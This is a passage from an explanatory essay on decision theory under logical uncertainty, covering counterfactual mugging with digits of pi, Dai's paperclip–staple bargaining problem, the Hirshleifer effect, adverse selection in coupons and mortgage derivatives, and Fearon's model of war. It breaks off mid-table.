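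His appeal to existence is also hard to reconcile with the original problem. In a postscript to *Counterfactual Mugging*, he asked readers to assume that the coin was deterministic and landed the same way in practically all of reality. The heads branch then doesn't exist either, so if paying is still right, the reason can't be that the other branch is real. The two cases still differ because heads would have been consistent and an odd digit would not, but it isn't obvious why this should matter when neither ever happens.

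Another participant defended paying by pointing out that about half of all logical coins fall each way. Over 100 games with different digits, a player who always pays can expect 50 × $10,000 − 50 × $100 = $495,000. Nesov answered that this was a different problem, because the player would be coordinating with players in other games, while the thought experiment contains only one game. Both agreed that the problem should state its scope. Nesov changed his mind several times during the exchange and at one point said he no longer knew the correct decision.

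### What Omega predicts when the digit is odd

Suppose Omega uses the next digit instead, the 10,001st, which is 5. To decide whether to give the player $10,000, he has to predict what she would do if this digit were even. In the discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a commenter called jacobt argued that this question has no answer if she always checks the digit herself. The digit is odd, so asking what she would do after verifying that it is even means asking what she would do after correctly verifying a falsehood. One could ask instead what she would do if her calculation malfunctioned, but then the problem is partly about whether she can trust her own mind.

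Nesov had proposed an answer to this in 2009: treat the player as a program. Part of the program computes the digit and reports whether it is odd. Omega replaces that report with "even", leaves everything else alone, and runs the result. The altered program contains no contradiction, because it is only a slightly different program. A player who planned to pay only for odd digits would refuse after this alteration, so she wouldn't get the $10,000.

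This works well if knowledge of the digit enters the program at a single point. But suppose the player computes the digit by two methods and refuses all deals when they disagree. If Omega alters only one of the results, he will predict that she refuses, although she would have paid if the digit really had been even. The problem is worse for simpler facts, such as whether 1 is odd, because so much of the program depends on them that Omega could alter it in many ways, with different results. What the player "would have done" then depends on which alteration Omega chooses.

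Chris Leong's *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty* (2020) suggests that Omega should change only what the player is told. Omega tells a copy of her program that the digit is even and sees what it does. A program has some response to every message, true or false, so the prediction is always well defined. But it may not be the prediction Omega needs, because a player who checks the digit will find that the message is false and may refuse to pay a supposedly honest Omega who has lied to her. To prevent this, Omega would have to falsify her check as well, which again means altering her program.

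In reply to Leong, Abram Demski proposed a card game that avoids impossible suppositions. Alice draws a High or a Low card and may show it to Bob, who can predict her strategy but not her card. Bob states his honest probability p that the card is High, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows her Low cards, she loses nothing on those, but Bob can tell that a hidden card is High, so she loses $1 whenever she draws High, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, p is 1/2 and she loses 25 cents every time.

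When Alice holds a Low card, she is in the same position as Omega's player, because hiding it costs her 25 cents for the sake of a hand she doesn't have. Demski suggests dealing the card with a pseudorandom generator that neither player can predict. A High card is then mathematically impossible whenever she holds a Low one, but hiding the card is still ordinary good play. Bob only has to reason about her strategy. Leong remarked that in a single game she has no reason to hide a Low card unless Bob is a powerful predictor. If he is, the example is the most natural case for paying, and it suggests that jacobt's difficulty comes from how Omega makes his prediction, not from the use of a logical coin.

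### Choosing the shorter proof

Another reply to jacobt keeps the impossible supposition and gives Omega a rule for handling it. In classical logic a falsehood implies everything, so if the digit is odd, Omega can prove both "if the digit is even, she pays" and "if the digit is even, she refuses". Under the rule, he believes whichever statement has the shorter proof.

If a player would pay, there is a short proof that she pays when the digit is even, because Omega only has to read her program and see what it does in that case. To prove that she refuses when the digit is even, he has to compute the digit, show that it is odd, and derive her refusal from the contradiction. If reading the program takes a thousand steps and computing the digit takes a trillion, he will conclude that she pays and give her the $10,000.

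But the rule fails if the fact is easy to prove. Suppose Omega bases the game on whether 1 equals 1. He can disprove "1 does not equal 1" in a line, so "if 1 does not equal 1, she refuses" may have a shorter proof than any that involves reading her program. She would then lose her reward even if she was willing to pay. One defence is that a logical coin has to be harder to settle than simple facts about the player. An agent who could see from the start that 1 equals 1 would never have committed to paying.

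The player may be unable to tell whether the coin is that hard. A comment on Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* shows this in a small model. The player can find only short proofs. The predictor can also find medium-length proofs, which are enough to simulate the player, but settling the digit requires a long proof. The player adds up what each action would earn in the even and odd cases and picks the action with the highest total she can prove. She can prove that paying earns a total of −$100 + $10,000 = $9,900, so she pays.

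But she can't prove that refusing would earn nothing. For all she knows, a medium-length proof shows that the digit is odd. The predictor could then prove anything about the even case, including that a refuser pays, so he would reward everybody. Refusing would earn $10,000, $100 more than paying. She pays in the model only because she can't work out what refusing would earn. Demski answered that a player who uses probabilities could reasonably guess, from experience or from the assumptions behind cryptography, that a given digit is hard to compute. This seems a fair answer for remote digits of pi, which many people have tried to compute quickly, but it relies on a guess instead of a proof.

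The rule can also pick the wrong statement when the fact is hard. Scott Garrabrant conjectured that if one implication has a much shorter proof than the competing one, the first correctly describes what would have happened. Sam Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* considers an agent with two options. Option 1 pays $10 if the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent and nothing otherwise. Option 2 pays $5. The agent takes option 1 only if it can prove from those axioms that option 1 would pay $10.

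No such proof exists, because Kurt Gödel showed that consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency. The agent therefore takes option 2. Since the axioms are consistent, it seems clear that option 1 would have paid $10. Yet the axioms prove that if the agent takes option 1, it gets nothing. The agent would take option 1 only if it had found a proof from the axioms that they are consistent. By Gödel's theorem, such a proof exists only if the axioms are inconsistent, and in that case option 1 pays nothing.

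This reasoning is valid, but it runs backwards, from the agent's action to the proof that would have caused it. Someone who asks what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently wants to change the action and leave its causes alone. In a variant where the agent looks only for proofs up to a fixed length, both implications are provable, and the misleading one has a much shorter proof. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed an improved rule, but it fails on another of Eisenstat's counterexamples.

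These examples use agents that search for proofs about their own actions. A player who simply pays when asked is much easier to predict, so the rule may work well enough for her. But without a general account of what follows from a false mathematical statement, it is hard to say when to trust the rule.

### A tower of 2s

Even if Omega predicts correctly, the player still has to know how much weight to give the impossible case. Garrabrant shows this with the first digit of a tower of five 2s, in which each 2 is the exponent of the one below. The tower equals 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, which has 19,729 digits, and the player knows that the first is 2. Omega shows her the program he follows. The program computes the first digit, and if it is even, Omega asks her for $10. If it is odd, Omega predicts whether she would have paid for an even one, and gives her $9 if so.

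She can't rely on this program to describe the odd case, because if the digit were odd, Omega might not exist or might run different code. So she has to imagine a world with an odd first digit and check that Omega plays the same game there. In that world, Omega has to imagine a world with an even first digit that matches the real one. Garrabrant assumes that all of these conditions hold. She then knows that she loses $10 by paying in the even world and gains $9 by being a payer in the odd one.

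She can't tell from inside either world how likely it was, because in each one the digit she sees is simply the true one. Garrabrant asks what probability she would give to an even first digit if she didn't know what it was. By Benford's law, the chance of a 2, 4, 6 or 8 is 39.11 per cent, so a policy of paying is worth 0.6089 × $9 − 0.3911 × $10, or about $1.57. He concludes that she should pay.

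Other states of ignorance give other answers.

| What the player supposes about the first digit | Chance that it is even | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| it is a 2 | 100% | −$10.00 |
| odd and even are equally likely | 50% | −$0.50 |
| the nine digits from 1 to 9 are equally likely | 44.44% | +$0.56 |
| it follows Benford's law | 39.11% | +$1.57 |

Paying is worthwhile if the chance of an even digit is below 9/19, or about 47 per cent. Benford's law is the best-informed of the three guesses, since the first digits of powers of 2 follow it in the long run. But someone who had looked only at the first twenty powers of 2 would have seen exactly half begin with an even digit, and would have refused to pay.

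The player must also choose carefully what to pretend not to know. If she forgets the first digit but can still use logarithms, she can recover it with a calculator. The product of 65,536 and log₁₀ 2 is about 19,728.3018, and 10 to the power 0.3018 is about 2.0035, so the number begins with a 2. She gets 39.11 per cent only if she applies Benford's law without doing this calculation. With Nesov's stakes, her choice of what to forget would hardly matter, because the $10,000 prize makes up for almost any error in the probabilities. When the prize and the payment are close in size, that choice determines whether she should pay. Demski sees no clear line between knowing too much and knowing too little when fixing a policy.

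### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

Leong and the LessWrong user cousin_it independently devised a version of the mugging in which these probabilities make no difference. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if he predicts that the player would have paid had it landed the other way. In Leong's logical version, the parity of a digit replaces the coin, and Omega predicts how the player would respond to a message giving the opposite parity.

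| Player's policy | Result if the digit is even | Result if the digit is odd |
|---|---|---|
| always pay | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| pay only if it is even | −$100 | +$10,000 |
| pay only if it is odd | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| never pay | $0 | $0 |

The name comes from the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Similarly, the player here saves $100 by refusing, whatever she would have done if the parity had been different. But if she would refuse for either parity, she gets nothing, while someone who always pays gets $9,900.

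Leong takes this as evidence against a common reason for refusing to pay in the original mugging, that a player should ignore what she would have done in cases that didn't happen. *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, his later version with a coin, makes the stakes more lopsided. Omega tosses the coin, predicts what the player would have done if it had landed the other way, and seals the prediction in an envelope. Omega then explains the game and asks for $1. If the envelope says that she would have refused, he does her $1 million in damage.

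A sceptic replied that only his counterpart after the other toss could be punished, and that this counterpart doesn't exist. But the envelope and the damage are both in the real world. A prediction about something that never happens can still affect the player, so she has a reason to care what it is.

She has no such reason in the original mugging, where no prediction by Omega can help her once the coin has landed tails. Demski calls a problem *all-upside* if the player herself is better off for reasoning updatelessly, and *mixed-upside* if the gains go to a possible self she no longer believes exists. He counts the mugging as mixed-upside, and Leong describes his own logical game as all-upside. Someone could consistently pay in that game and refuse in the mugging. Demski also points out that paying in Leong's game doesn't require an updateless theory. *Evidential decision theory*, which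 judges an action by what it indicates about the rest of the world, also recommends paying if the player believes that her two choices are strongly correlated. Paying now would then be good evidence that Omega had predicted she would pay in the other case.

An all-upside game suits a logical coin well, because a policy of always paying earns $9,900 whatever the player's earlier credence in an even digit. But this policy requires her to pay even when she can prove that Omega's message is false. Suppose she instead checks every digit and pays only if Omega has reported it correctly. When the digit is even, he tells her so and she pays $100. He then works out how her program would respond if told that the digit is odd, finds that it would refuse, and gives her nothing. She loses $100, while a player who never paid would have broken even.

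## A bargain that fails once the fact is computed

In counterfactual mugging, Omega follows a fixed rule and only the player makes a decision. In Wei Dai's *a problem about bargaining and logical uncertainty* (dated 21 March 2012 in *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*), both sides make one. Two agents would gain enormously from a deal that depends on a digit of pi, as long as neither knows the digit.

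### Paperclips and staples

A paperclip maximiser cares only about how many paperclips exist, and a staple maximiser cares only about how many staples exist. Omega computes the millionth digit of pi. If it is odd, he puts the paperclip maximiser in control of a universe that can hold either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If it is even, he puts the staple maximiser in control of a universe that can hold either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. Either way, the agent in control can make far more of what the other agent wants than of what it wants itself.

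In Dai's story, the paperclip maximiser wakes up in control. Omega says the digit is odd, and the agent's own calculator gives the same result. The staple maximiser then asks it to hand over the universe, because the two would have promised to swap if they had met before either knew the digit.

The expected values below use a credence of 1/2 that the digit is odd.

| Who hands over control when they have it | Digit odd | Digit even | Expected paperclips | Expected staples |
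|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 10¹⁰ paperclips | 10¹⁰ staples | 5 × 10⁹ | 5 × 10⁹ |
| both | 10²⁰ staples | 10²⁰ paperclips | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 5 × 10¹⁹ |
| only the paperclip maximiser | 10²⁰ staples | 10¹⁰ staples | 0 | 5 × 10¹⁹ + 5 × 10⁹ |
| only the staple maximiser | 10¹⁰ paperclips | 10²⁰ paperclips | 5 × 10¹⁹ + 5 × 10⁹ | 0 |

Each agent does ten billion times better by its own measure if both hand over control than if neither does. The paperclip maximiser would want the swap even if it thought the chance of an even digit was only 1 in a billion, rather than 1/2.

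Each agent would do slightly better still if it alone kept control. Keeping control adds 5 × 10⁹ to an agent's expected total whatever the other does, so while neither knows the digit, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, as Vladimir Nesov observed in the discussion of Dai's post. To cooperate, they need either a binding contract or good reason to think they will decide alike. Another participant assumed they would have such a reason, since trading with an unknown program would be pointless.

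Once both know the digit is odd, the paperclip maximiser would lose 10¹⁰ paperclips by handing over control and gain none. The staple maximiser has nothing to offer in return.

Dai saw a difficulty with either answer. If the staple maximiser is right, agents should honour deals they would have made before learning facts they now know, and it is unclear how much they should pretend not to know. If the staple maximiser is wrong, he asked, would it also have been a mistake to agree to the swap before anyone knew the digit?

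### Dai and Nesov

Nesov first answered that the paperclip maximiser should keep everything. He thought of the agent as making a joint plan with the counterpart that would have been in control if the result had been different. With a tossed coin, one of them sees heads and the other sees tails, so they have to set the result aside to reach a common plan, and without it the swap looks good to both. But both can compute a digit of pi, so Nesov thought their plan could take it as given. The plan would then favour the universe that the digit allows, where the paperclip maximiser is in control.

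This assumes that the counterpart would also find the digit to be odd. But a staple maximiser in control of its universe would have a calculator that showed "even". Nesov's answer works if the digit's real value counts as common knowledge in the impossible case too, and much of the dispute is about whether it should.

Dai replied with a case in which Omega explains the game while the agent still can't compute the digit, and offers to replace the agent with one that will later hand over control. Accepting gives an even chance of 10²⁰ paperclips instead of an even chance of 10¹⁰, so it seems right to accept, just as it seemed right to write a program that pays in counterfactual mugging. Dai said that the first of his two versions of updateless decision theory would accept the replacement and the second would hand over control without being replaced, so if Nesov was right, both versions were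 wrong.

Nesov asked what the replacement would achieve, since an agent that will have enough computing power later can put off the decision until then. He allowed exceptions for an agent that expects to be short of computing power later, or that needs to show its commitment to others who couldn't follow its more complicated reasoning. Dai said the agent would have plenty of computing power later, and asked how it could justify turning down the better gamble now. Nesov admitted he was confused, and Dai said he was too.

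Nesov was troubled that learning the digit seemed to make things worse for both agents, whatever the digit was. Before the calculation, each could expect 5 × 10¹⁹ of what it wanted. Afterwards, the winner can get 10¹⁰ and the loser nothing. This is possible because the calculation also changes what the other agent is willing to do. If the gamble were fixed, its values after good and bad news would have to average to its original value, but 10¹⁰ and 0 average only 5 × 10⁹.

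Nesov at one point decided that there was nothing wrong with this, but he withdrew that answer in a note added to the same comment. He had reasoned that the 10²⁰ can only go from the winner to the loser. A winner that doesn't know it has won may cooperate in case it turns out to be the loser. Once it knows, it no longer has that motive, and the loser has no leverage over it.

He also suggested that the real winner and loser might decide together with the pair that would have existed if the digit had been even. All four would set aside the digit and their own roles, agree to swap, and then use what they knew to carry out the agreement. The second pair would have to know that they were impossible, but Nesov thought they could still reason, and compared them to a theory of arithmetic that includes the claim that arithmetic is inconsistent.

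*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, which works on a variant of Dai's problem, offers a way to assign probabilities to results in such impossible cases. The agent gives some weight to arithmetic plus the claim that the digit is even, and some to arithmetic plus the claim that it is odd. One of these theories is inconsistent, so the method relies on the length of proofs, like the shorter-proof rule for Omega's predictions. The agent draws proofs at random, with probabilities that depend on their length, and keeps those that lead from a given choice of its own to some result. The probability of a result is the share of these proofs that reach it. If short proofs are more likely to be drawn, the agent could put a high value on handing over control even after computing the digit. But this requires short proofs that link its own choice to the staple maximiser's, and these may not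 exist if the two programs are very different.

Nesov's point about leverage describes well how an informed winner will behave if it cares only about the paperclips it can still produce. It doesn't answer Dai's question about the replacement, because the agent that receives that offer doesn't yet know whether it has won. Someone could accept the replacement beforehand and still refuse the staple maximiser if no such offer had come. So the fact that the staple maximiser is wrong doesn't show that an early agreement would have been a mistake. An agent that takes this position loses the larger prize whenever it first hears of the game too late.

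### Other universes with the roles reversed

Nesov's objection to counting other games in counterfactual mugging applies here too. He thought handing over control was right only to the extent that the case couldn't be isolated from others like it.

Suppose there is a second universe, just as real as the first, controlled by a staple maximiser that can make either 10¹⁰ staples or 10²⁰ paperclips. If both agents keep control, the two universes together contain 10¹⁰ paperclips and 10¹⁰ staples. If both hand over control, they contain 10²⁰ of each. The paperclip maximiser now has an ordinary reason to give up its universe, because it gets far more paperclips in the other one. It doesn't need to be uncertain about anything or care about impossible worlds.

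A comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* applies this argument to a vast number of universes, with the roles reversed in almost half of them. The commenter added that the argument then doesn't need pi. Omega could fly to a planet, find two agents with unrelated goals, and offer one of them a choice between a little of what it wants and a lot of what the other wants.

The case for handing over control then assumes that universes with the roles reversed exist and that the agents in them will reciprocate. One participant in the discussion of Dai's post said he would trade only with an agent that was certain to make the same decision in his position, and he thought he could never know this about another human.

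The bargain also works only for some goals. The commenter asked what would happen if the agent wanted pieces of paper saying that the millionth digit of pi is odd. Its goal would then involve the digit itself, and it is no longer clear what the reversed case would be. Another problem arises if one agent wants as many paperclips *minus* staples as possible and its rival wants the opposite, because any gain for one is an equal loss for the other. At a credence of 1/2, swapping and keeping control both have an expected value of zero for each agent.

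Dai's argument about the replacement needs only one game and an agent that doesn't yet know the digit, so it doesn't rely on other universes.

### A forecast that ruins an insurance contract

Economists already knew of deals that both sides want until they learn something. In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) showed that public information can make everyone worse off if it arrives before they trade, a result now called the *Hirshleifer effect*.

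Greta and Hugh are farmers. Greta's field yields 9 sacks of corn in a wet year and 1 in a dry year, while Hugh's yields 1 in a wet year and 9 in a dry year. Wet and dry years are equally likely. Suppose each farmer's satisfaction is the square root of the number of sacks they have, so that an extra sack adds less satisfaction when they already have many.

| | Wet year | Dry year | Average satisfaction | Equivalent to a certain |
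|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greta alone | 9 sacks | 1 sack | 2 | 4 sacks |
| Hugh alone | 1 sack | 9 sacks | 2 | 4 sacks |
| each, if they share equally | 5 sacks | 5 sacks | 2.24 | 5 sacks |

Greta and Hugh would both sign a contract to share the harvest, which is worth an extra sack to each. But if a reliable forecaster announces a wet year before they sign, Greta can count on 9 sacks and won't give up 4. If the forecaster announces a dry year, Hugh will refuse instead. The forecast does no harm once they have signed, but until then each would pay up to one sack to keep the forecaster quiet. Hirshleifer concludes that a whole community of people who dislike risk would also pay to prevent such an announcement.

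The effect depends on people having different things to lose. In Hirshleifer's main numerical example, everyone owns claims to 200 units of corn in one state of the world and 80 in the other. A public announcement changes the prices but not how much corn each person has, because they had no insurance to offer each other.

A forecast can also be useful enough to make up for the lost insurance. If Greta and Hugh learn the weather before planting, whoever faces the bad year might switch to a hardier crop. Both would prefer the forecast to the contract if the switch raised the poor harvest from 1 sack to more than about 2.2. *The Two Faces of Information*, a working paper on economies without formal insurance contracts, models both effects. Public information helps people protect themselves, but it limits how much risk they can trade. Under some conditions, even free and accurate information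 is undesirable.

Greta and Hugh always have ten sacks between them, and they gain only by spreading the risk. Dai's agents don't mind risk, and they gain because each controls a universe better suited to the other's goal. In both cases, the party that would have to give something up agrees only while it might still receive something instead. This makes Nesov's result less strange. Free information can hurt people who are trying to make a deal, even though it can't hurt someone who decides alone, on average, because she can ignore it.

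The comparison doesn't fully support the staple maximiser's argument. An economist would advise Greta and Hugh to sign before the forecast. But the argument also implies that if they hadn't signed, Greta would owe Hugh 4 of her 9 sacks because she would have agreed to share the day before, and few people would agree with that.

### Losing the deal by thinking

Hirshleifer distinguishes *foreknowledge* from *discovery*. Foreknowledge concerns facts like tomorrow's weather, which everyone will learn eventually, so the only advantage is in knowing them early. Discovery concerns facts that may already be true but that nobody will learn unless someone finds them out, and one of his examples is the millionth digit of pi. In his analysis, people therefore plan around the chance that a fact is true *and* that someone establishes it in time. If the chance of an odd digit is 1/2 and there is an 80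 per cent chance that anyone computes it before a contract expires, the contract has a 40 per cent chance of paying out on "odd".

Suppose an uncle's will leaves Greta 9 gold coins and Hugh 1 if the millionth digit is odd, and the reverse if it is even. They would again like to agree on 5 each. They could pay the forecaster to keep quiet about the weather, but there is no one to pay in the case of the digit. If both run a short program on the way to the lawyer's office, one of them will refuse to sign. The deal fails because they computed the digit, even though neither received any new evidence.

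To keep the deal available, both heirs have to avoid computing the digit until they sign, and each has to trust the other to do the same. If only one of them computes it, the other is bargaining with someone who has private information. Bounded reasoners can insure each other against a mathematical fact only until they work it out, so two logically omniscient heirs could never make the deal, because they would always know the digit.

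Dai gives the practical example of two people who are building an AI together and have to agree on its goals. They could settle now on a weighted average of their goals, or give the AI both sets of goals and let it choose the weights by a formal bargaining rule later, once it knows more. In the paperclip problem, an AI that gave equal weight to each paperclip and each staple would carry out the swap automatically, since it would always make whichever it could make more of. Each side could expect 5 × 10¹⁹ of what it wanted.

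Suppose the AI waits until it knows the digit and then applies John Nash's bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. If the universe can be divided and both sides get nothing without an agreement, the AI will split the universe in half. Each side's expected total is about 2.5 × 10¹⁹, or half as much. If the side in control can keep everything when talks fail, it has nothing to gain from an agreement, and the expected total drops to 5 × 10⁹.

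Fixing the weights early is also risky, because if staples turned out to be easier to make whatever the digit was, an AI with equal weights would never make a single paperclip. One participant took Dai's problem as a reason to keep conflicting goals separate until more of the logical facts are known. Nesov called this the safe default, because keeping information does little harm when nobody knows whether it will matter. But waiting can do harm that isn't obvious at first. If Greta and Hugh wait for the forecast, one of them will then refuse to sign.

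## Computing power compared with private information in bargaining

Wei Dai's paperclip and staple maximisers would both sign a contract to swap universes if neither knew the millionth digit of pi, but one would refuse if both knew it. Dai's post, *a problem about bargaining and logical uncertainty*, doesn't cover the case where only one agent can compute the digit before signing, but the outcome follows from his numbers.

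Suppose the staple maximiser has the faster computer, and the contract binds both agents once both have signed. If the digit is odd, the paperclip maximiser is due to get control. The staple maximiser then signs, because the swap brings it 10²⁰ staples instead of none. If the digit is even, the staple maximiser is due to get control, and it refuses because it would lose 10¹⁰ staples by signing and gain nothing. The contract therefore takes effect only when the digit is odd, and the paperclip maximiser then gives up 10¹⁰ paperclips and gets none in return.

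Signing lowers the paperclip maximiser's expected total from 5 × 10⁹ paperclips to zero, so it will refuse if it knows about the other agent's computer. The staple maximiser can then expect only 5 × 10⁹ staples, when it could have expected 5 × 10¹⁹ if it had been unable to do the calculation.

Economists call this pattern *adverse selection*: informed parties propose or accept mainly the deals that are bad for the uninformed. The classic account is Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, an article about mortgage securities, gives a simple numerical version. A used car in working order is worth $1,000, but one car in five is a "lemon" worth nothing, and only the sellers know which. A randomly chosen car is worth $800 on average, so buyers won't pay more than that. Owners of working cars then keep them, which leaves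 only lemons for sale, and buyers who realise this stop buying. Trade can resume if owners of working cars value them at $200 less than buyers do, perhaps because they are moving away and need cash. The article calls this necessary difference the *lemon cost*.

### A coupon only the seller can value

William Samuelson and Max Bazerman, who studied such negotiations in *The winner's curse in bilateral negotiations* (1984), devised a problem in which adverse selection prevents a trade that would always create value. As Thaler describes it in *The Winner's Curse* (1988), one company bids for another whose value depends on the results of an oil exploration, which only the target will know when it answers the bid.

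A program can replace the oil. A seller owns a coupon that would pay him v dollars or the buyer 1.5v dollars. The number v is the output of a published program that only the seller has the computing power to run. To the buyer, every value from 0 to 100 looks equally likely.

If the buyer offers $60, she loses money on average, even though the average coupon is worth $50 to the seller and $75 to her. The seller accepts $60 only if v is at most 60. The average v among those coupons is 30, so they are worth $45 on average to the buyer, and she loses an average of $15. In general, an accepted offer of x dollars buys a coupon worth 0.75x to her on average. She loses a quarter of what she pays on average, so her best offer is zero, even though every trade would create value. If the coupon were worth k times v to her, an accepted offer of x dollars would buy a coupon worth kx/2 on average, so she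 could expect a profit only if k were more than 2.

The buyer's ignorance does no harm by itself. If neither party could run the program, a price of $60 would give the seller an average gain of $10 and the buyer $15. If both could run it, they could settle on any price between v and 1.5v.

The outcome also depends on which side has the computer. If only the buyer can run the program and the seller sets the price, his best price is $112.50. She buys only when v is at least 75, so the coupons he sells would have paid him $87.50 on average, and he gains an average of $25 on each. A quarter of the trades go ahead, compared with none when only the seller knows v.

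Thaler reports that over 90 per cent of Samuelson and Bazerman's subjects made positive bids, mostly between $50 and $75, whether or not they were playing for money. In a later experiment by Sheryl Weiner, Bazerman and John Carroll, 69 business students played 20 rounds and saw the result of each. Only five learned to bid $1 or less, and the others showed no sign of learning. *The Origin of the Winner's Curse* (2009) calls the mistake robust and persistent. This mistake is different from the coupon buyer's inability to run the program. Her computer may be far too weak to run it, but she needs only a few lines of arithmetic to find the average value of the coupons she would actually get.

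### Private values and costly fights

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) starts from two classic results about bargains that fail because of private information. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem (1983) concerns one buyer and one seller, each of whom knows what the good is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other. The two values are independent, and their ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure beforehand that a trade is worthwhile. Either party may walk away, and no outsider contributes money. Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure can ensure that they trade whenever the buyer values the good more than the seller does.

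Each side gains by misstating its value. For example, a buyer who values a good at $80 believes that the seller's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. If she offers x dollars, she has an x per cent chance of gaining 80 − x dollars, so her best offer is $40. She then fails to trade with sellers whose values lie between $40 and $80, although both sides would have gained at a higher price. The result is the same whether the seller learned his value by inspecting the good or by running a program, as long as the buyer can assign probabilities to that value.

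James Fearon (1995) asked why rational countries fight wars when both would avoid the cost of fighting by agreeing on a division. Two of his explanations are that countries may be unable to make binding promises and that they have an incentive to misrepresent private information, such as their military strength. In a simple case with private information, two countries dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. Country 2 has a 60 per cent chance of winning if it is strong and a 20 per cent chance if it is weak. Country 1 believes there is a 20 per cent chance that country 2 is strong.

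A strong country 2 expects 60 − 10 = 50 from a war, so it will accept no less than 50, while a weak one will accept 10. If country 1 offers 50, it keeps 50. If it offers 10, it has an 80 per cent chance of keeping 90 and a 20 per cent chance of a war, from which it expects 40 − 10 = 30. The low offer is therefore worth 78 on average, so country 1 makes it and fights whenever country 2 is strong.

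*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* discusses an obvious remedy, a "mock fight" in which each side gets a share that matches its chance of winning. But each side may suspect the other of bluffing about its chances and be unable to check. The mock fight would fail in the same way if both countries had the same intelligence reports but only one could calculate from them who would win.

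### Hiding bad mortgages in public view

The coupon seller's advantage comes entirely from his computing power. Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012), in the full version of the article that discusses used cars, show that banks selling mortgage securities can exploit private information and the buyers' limited computing power together.

A *derivative* is a contract whose payments depend on other assets. One common type gives investors a claim to the first part of the repayments from a pool of mortgages. For example, a bank might pool 100 mortgages, each of which yields $1 million unless the borrower defaults, and sell a claim to the first $80 million. The buyer loses money only if more than 20 borrowers default. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of defaulting, the probability of a loss is less than 1 in 1,000. If the bank secretly knows that the chance is 15 per cent, the whole pool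 is worth $5 million less than it seems, but the buyer's claim loses less than $200,000 in value. The buyer therefore hardly needs to know what the bank knows. Peter DeMarzo proved that when a bank sells a single pool in this way, the lemon cost shrinks towards zero as the number of assets grows.

Arora and colleagues consider a bank that sells many such products at once. It sorts its mortgages into classes, such as loans in one region to people with similar credit scores. In a few classes, called lemons, every borrower defaults, while in the others each loan has a 50% chance of default. Only the bank knows which classes are lemons. Buyers know how many there could be and can see which loans are in each product. In the simplest version, a product pays a fixed sum unless too many of its loans default.

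If the bank mixes the loans at random, every product gets a few lemons, and its safety margin absorbs most of the losses. But the bank keeps whatever the products don't pay out, so it gains by putting extra lemons into some of them. Arora and colleagues call the rigged products a *booby trap*.

The effect is large even in a small example. A bank sells 1,000 products of 400 loans each, and each product fails if more than 230 of its loans default. Without lemons, a product has 200 defaults on average, with a standard deviation of 10, so about 1 of the 1,000 fails. If the bank has 8,000 lemon loans and spreads them at random, about 4 products fail. If it instead puts 60 lemons in each of 133 products, about 65 fail.

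Buyers can see all the information they need to detect a booby trap. A buyer with unlimited computing power could list every possible set of lemon classes and check whether any set appears too often in some group of products. She wouldn't have to know which classes are the lemons, because random mixing would almost never produce such a concentration. But there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 lemon classes from 1,000, too many to check one by one.

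To look for a shortcut, she could draw a dot for each product and each class, and join two dots whenever the product contains a loan from the class. A booby trap is a group of dots with unusually many lines between them, hidden in a network that otherwise looks random. Finding such a group is called the *planted dense subgraph problem*, and nobody knows a fast method that works at all sizes. Cryptographers have proposed an encryption scheme that relies partly on a version of this problem being hard. Arora and colleagues assume that no fast method exists within certain limits on the trap's size. Known methods already rule out almost any stronger assumption. They acknowledge that better methods would reduce the costs they calculate. A trap as crude as the 133 products above might already be easier to find.

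Their formulas give the lemon cost for different products when the expected number of lemon classes is n. The figures below are for 25 classes and 10,000 loans per product, and omit constant factors.

| What the bank sells | Lemon cost if buyers can search for traps | Lemon cost if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| the mortgages themselves | n | n |
| products that pay a fixed sum or nothing | n/4 | 5n |
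| claims to the first part of the repayments | n/400 | n/20 |

With the fixed-sum products, buyers who can't detect traps are worse off than if the bank had sold the mortgages directly. Claims to the first part of the repayments, which are more common in practice, reduce the lemon cost even for bounded buyers, but the remaining cost is twenty times as high as it would be for buyers who could search for traps. *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (2010) states more generally that, for the riskier products, the cost grows more slowly than the number of lemons if the buyer has unlimited time, but faster if the buyer is limited to polynomial time.

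The bank profits only because it has private information and the buyers have limited computing power. If it didn't know which classes were lemons, it couldn't work out which loans to pack together, even with a faster computer. If buyers had enough computing power to detect rigged products, they would refuse them, and the bank would gain nothing by rigging them.

The bank doesn't need a faster computer than its customers, because setting a trap is much easier than finding one. Arora and colleagues give a more extreme example based on factoring. Anyone can multiply 7,019 by 5,683 to get 39,888,977, but recovering the two primes takes longer, and for a suitably chosen number of 1,000 digits it is infeasible. A contract could name such a number and pay out if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole per cent, matches the last digit of one of the number's prime factors. With 39,888,977,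 it would pay at 3 or 9 per cent. The seller chose the primes, so he knows which rates would pay. He looks like a predictor to a buyer, though his computer may be no better than hers.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A car buyer needs the seller's permission to inspect the gearbox, but the coupon buyer can run a published program without asking anyone. She can rent a faster computer or, if the offer stays open, wait for her own to finish. The seller's advantage then lasts only until she has the result. If she had to factor a 1,000-digit number, no amount of rented computing time would help, and the seller's knowledge would be about as well protected as the car seller's.

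Catching up doesn't always save the deal, however. It restores trade in the coupon but not the swap of universes.

| Who can compute the answer before signing | The coupon | The swap of universes |
|---|---|---|
| neither side | they trade at a price between $50 and $75 | both sign |
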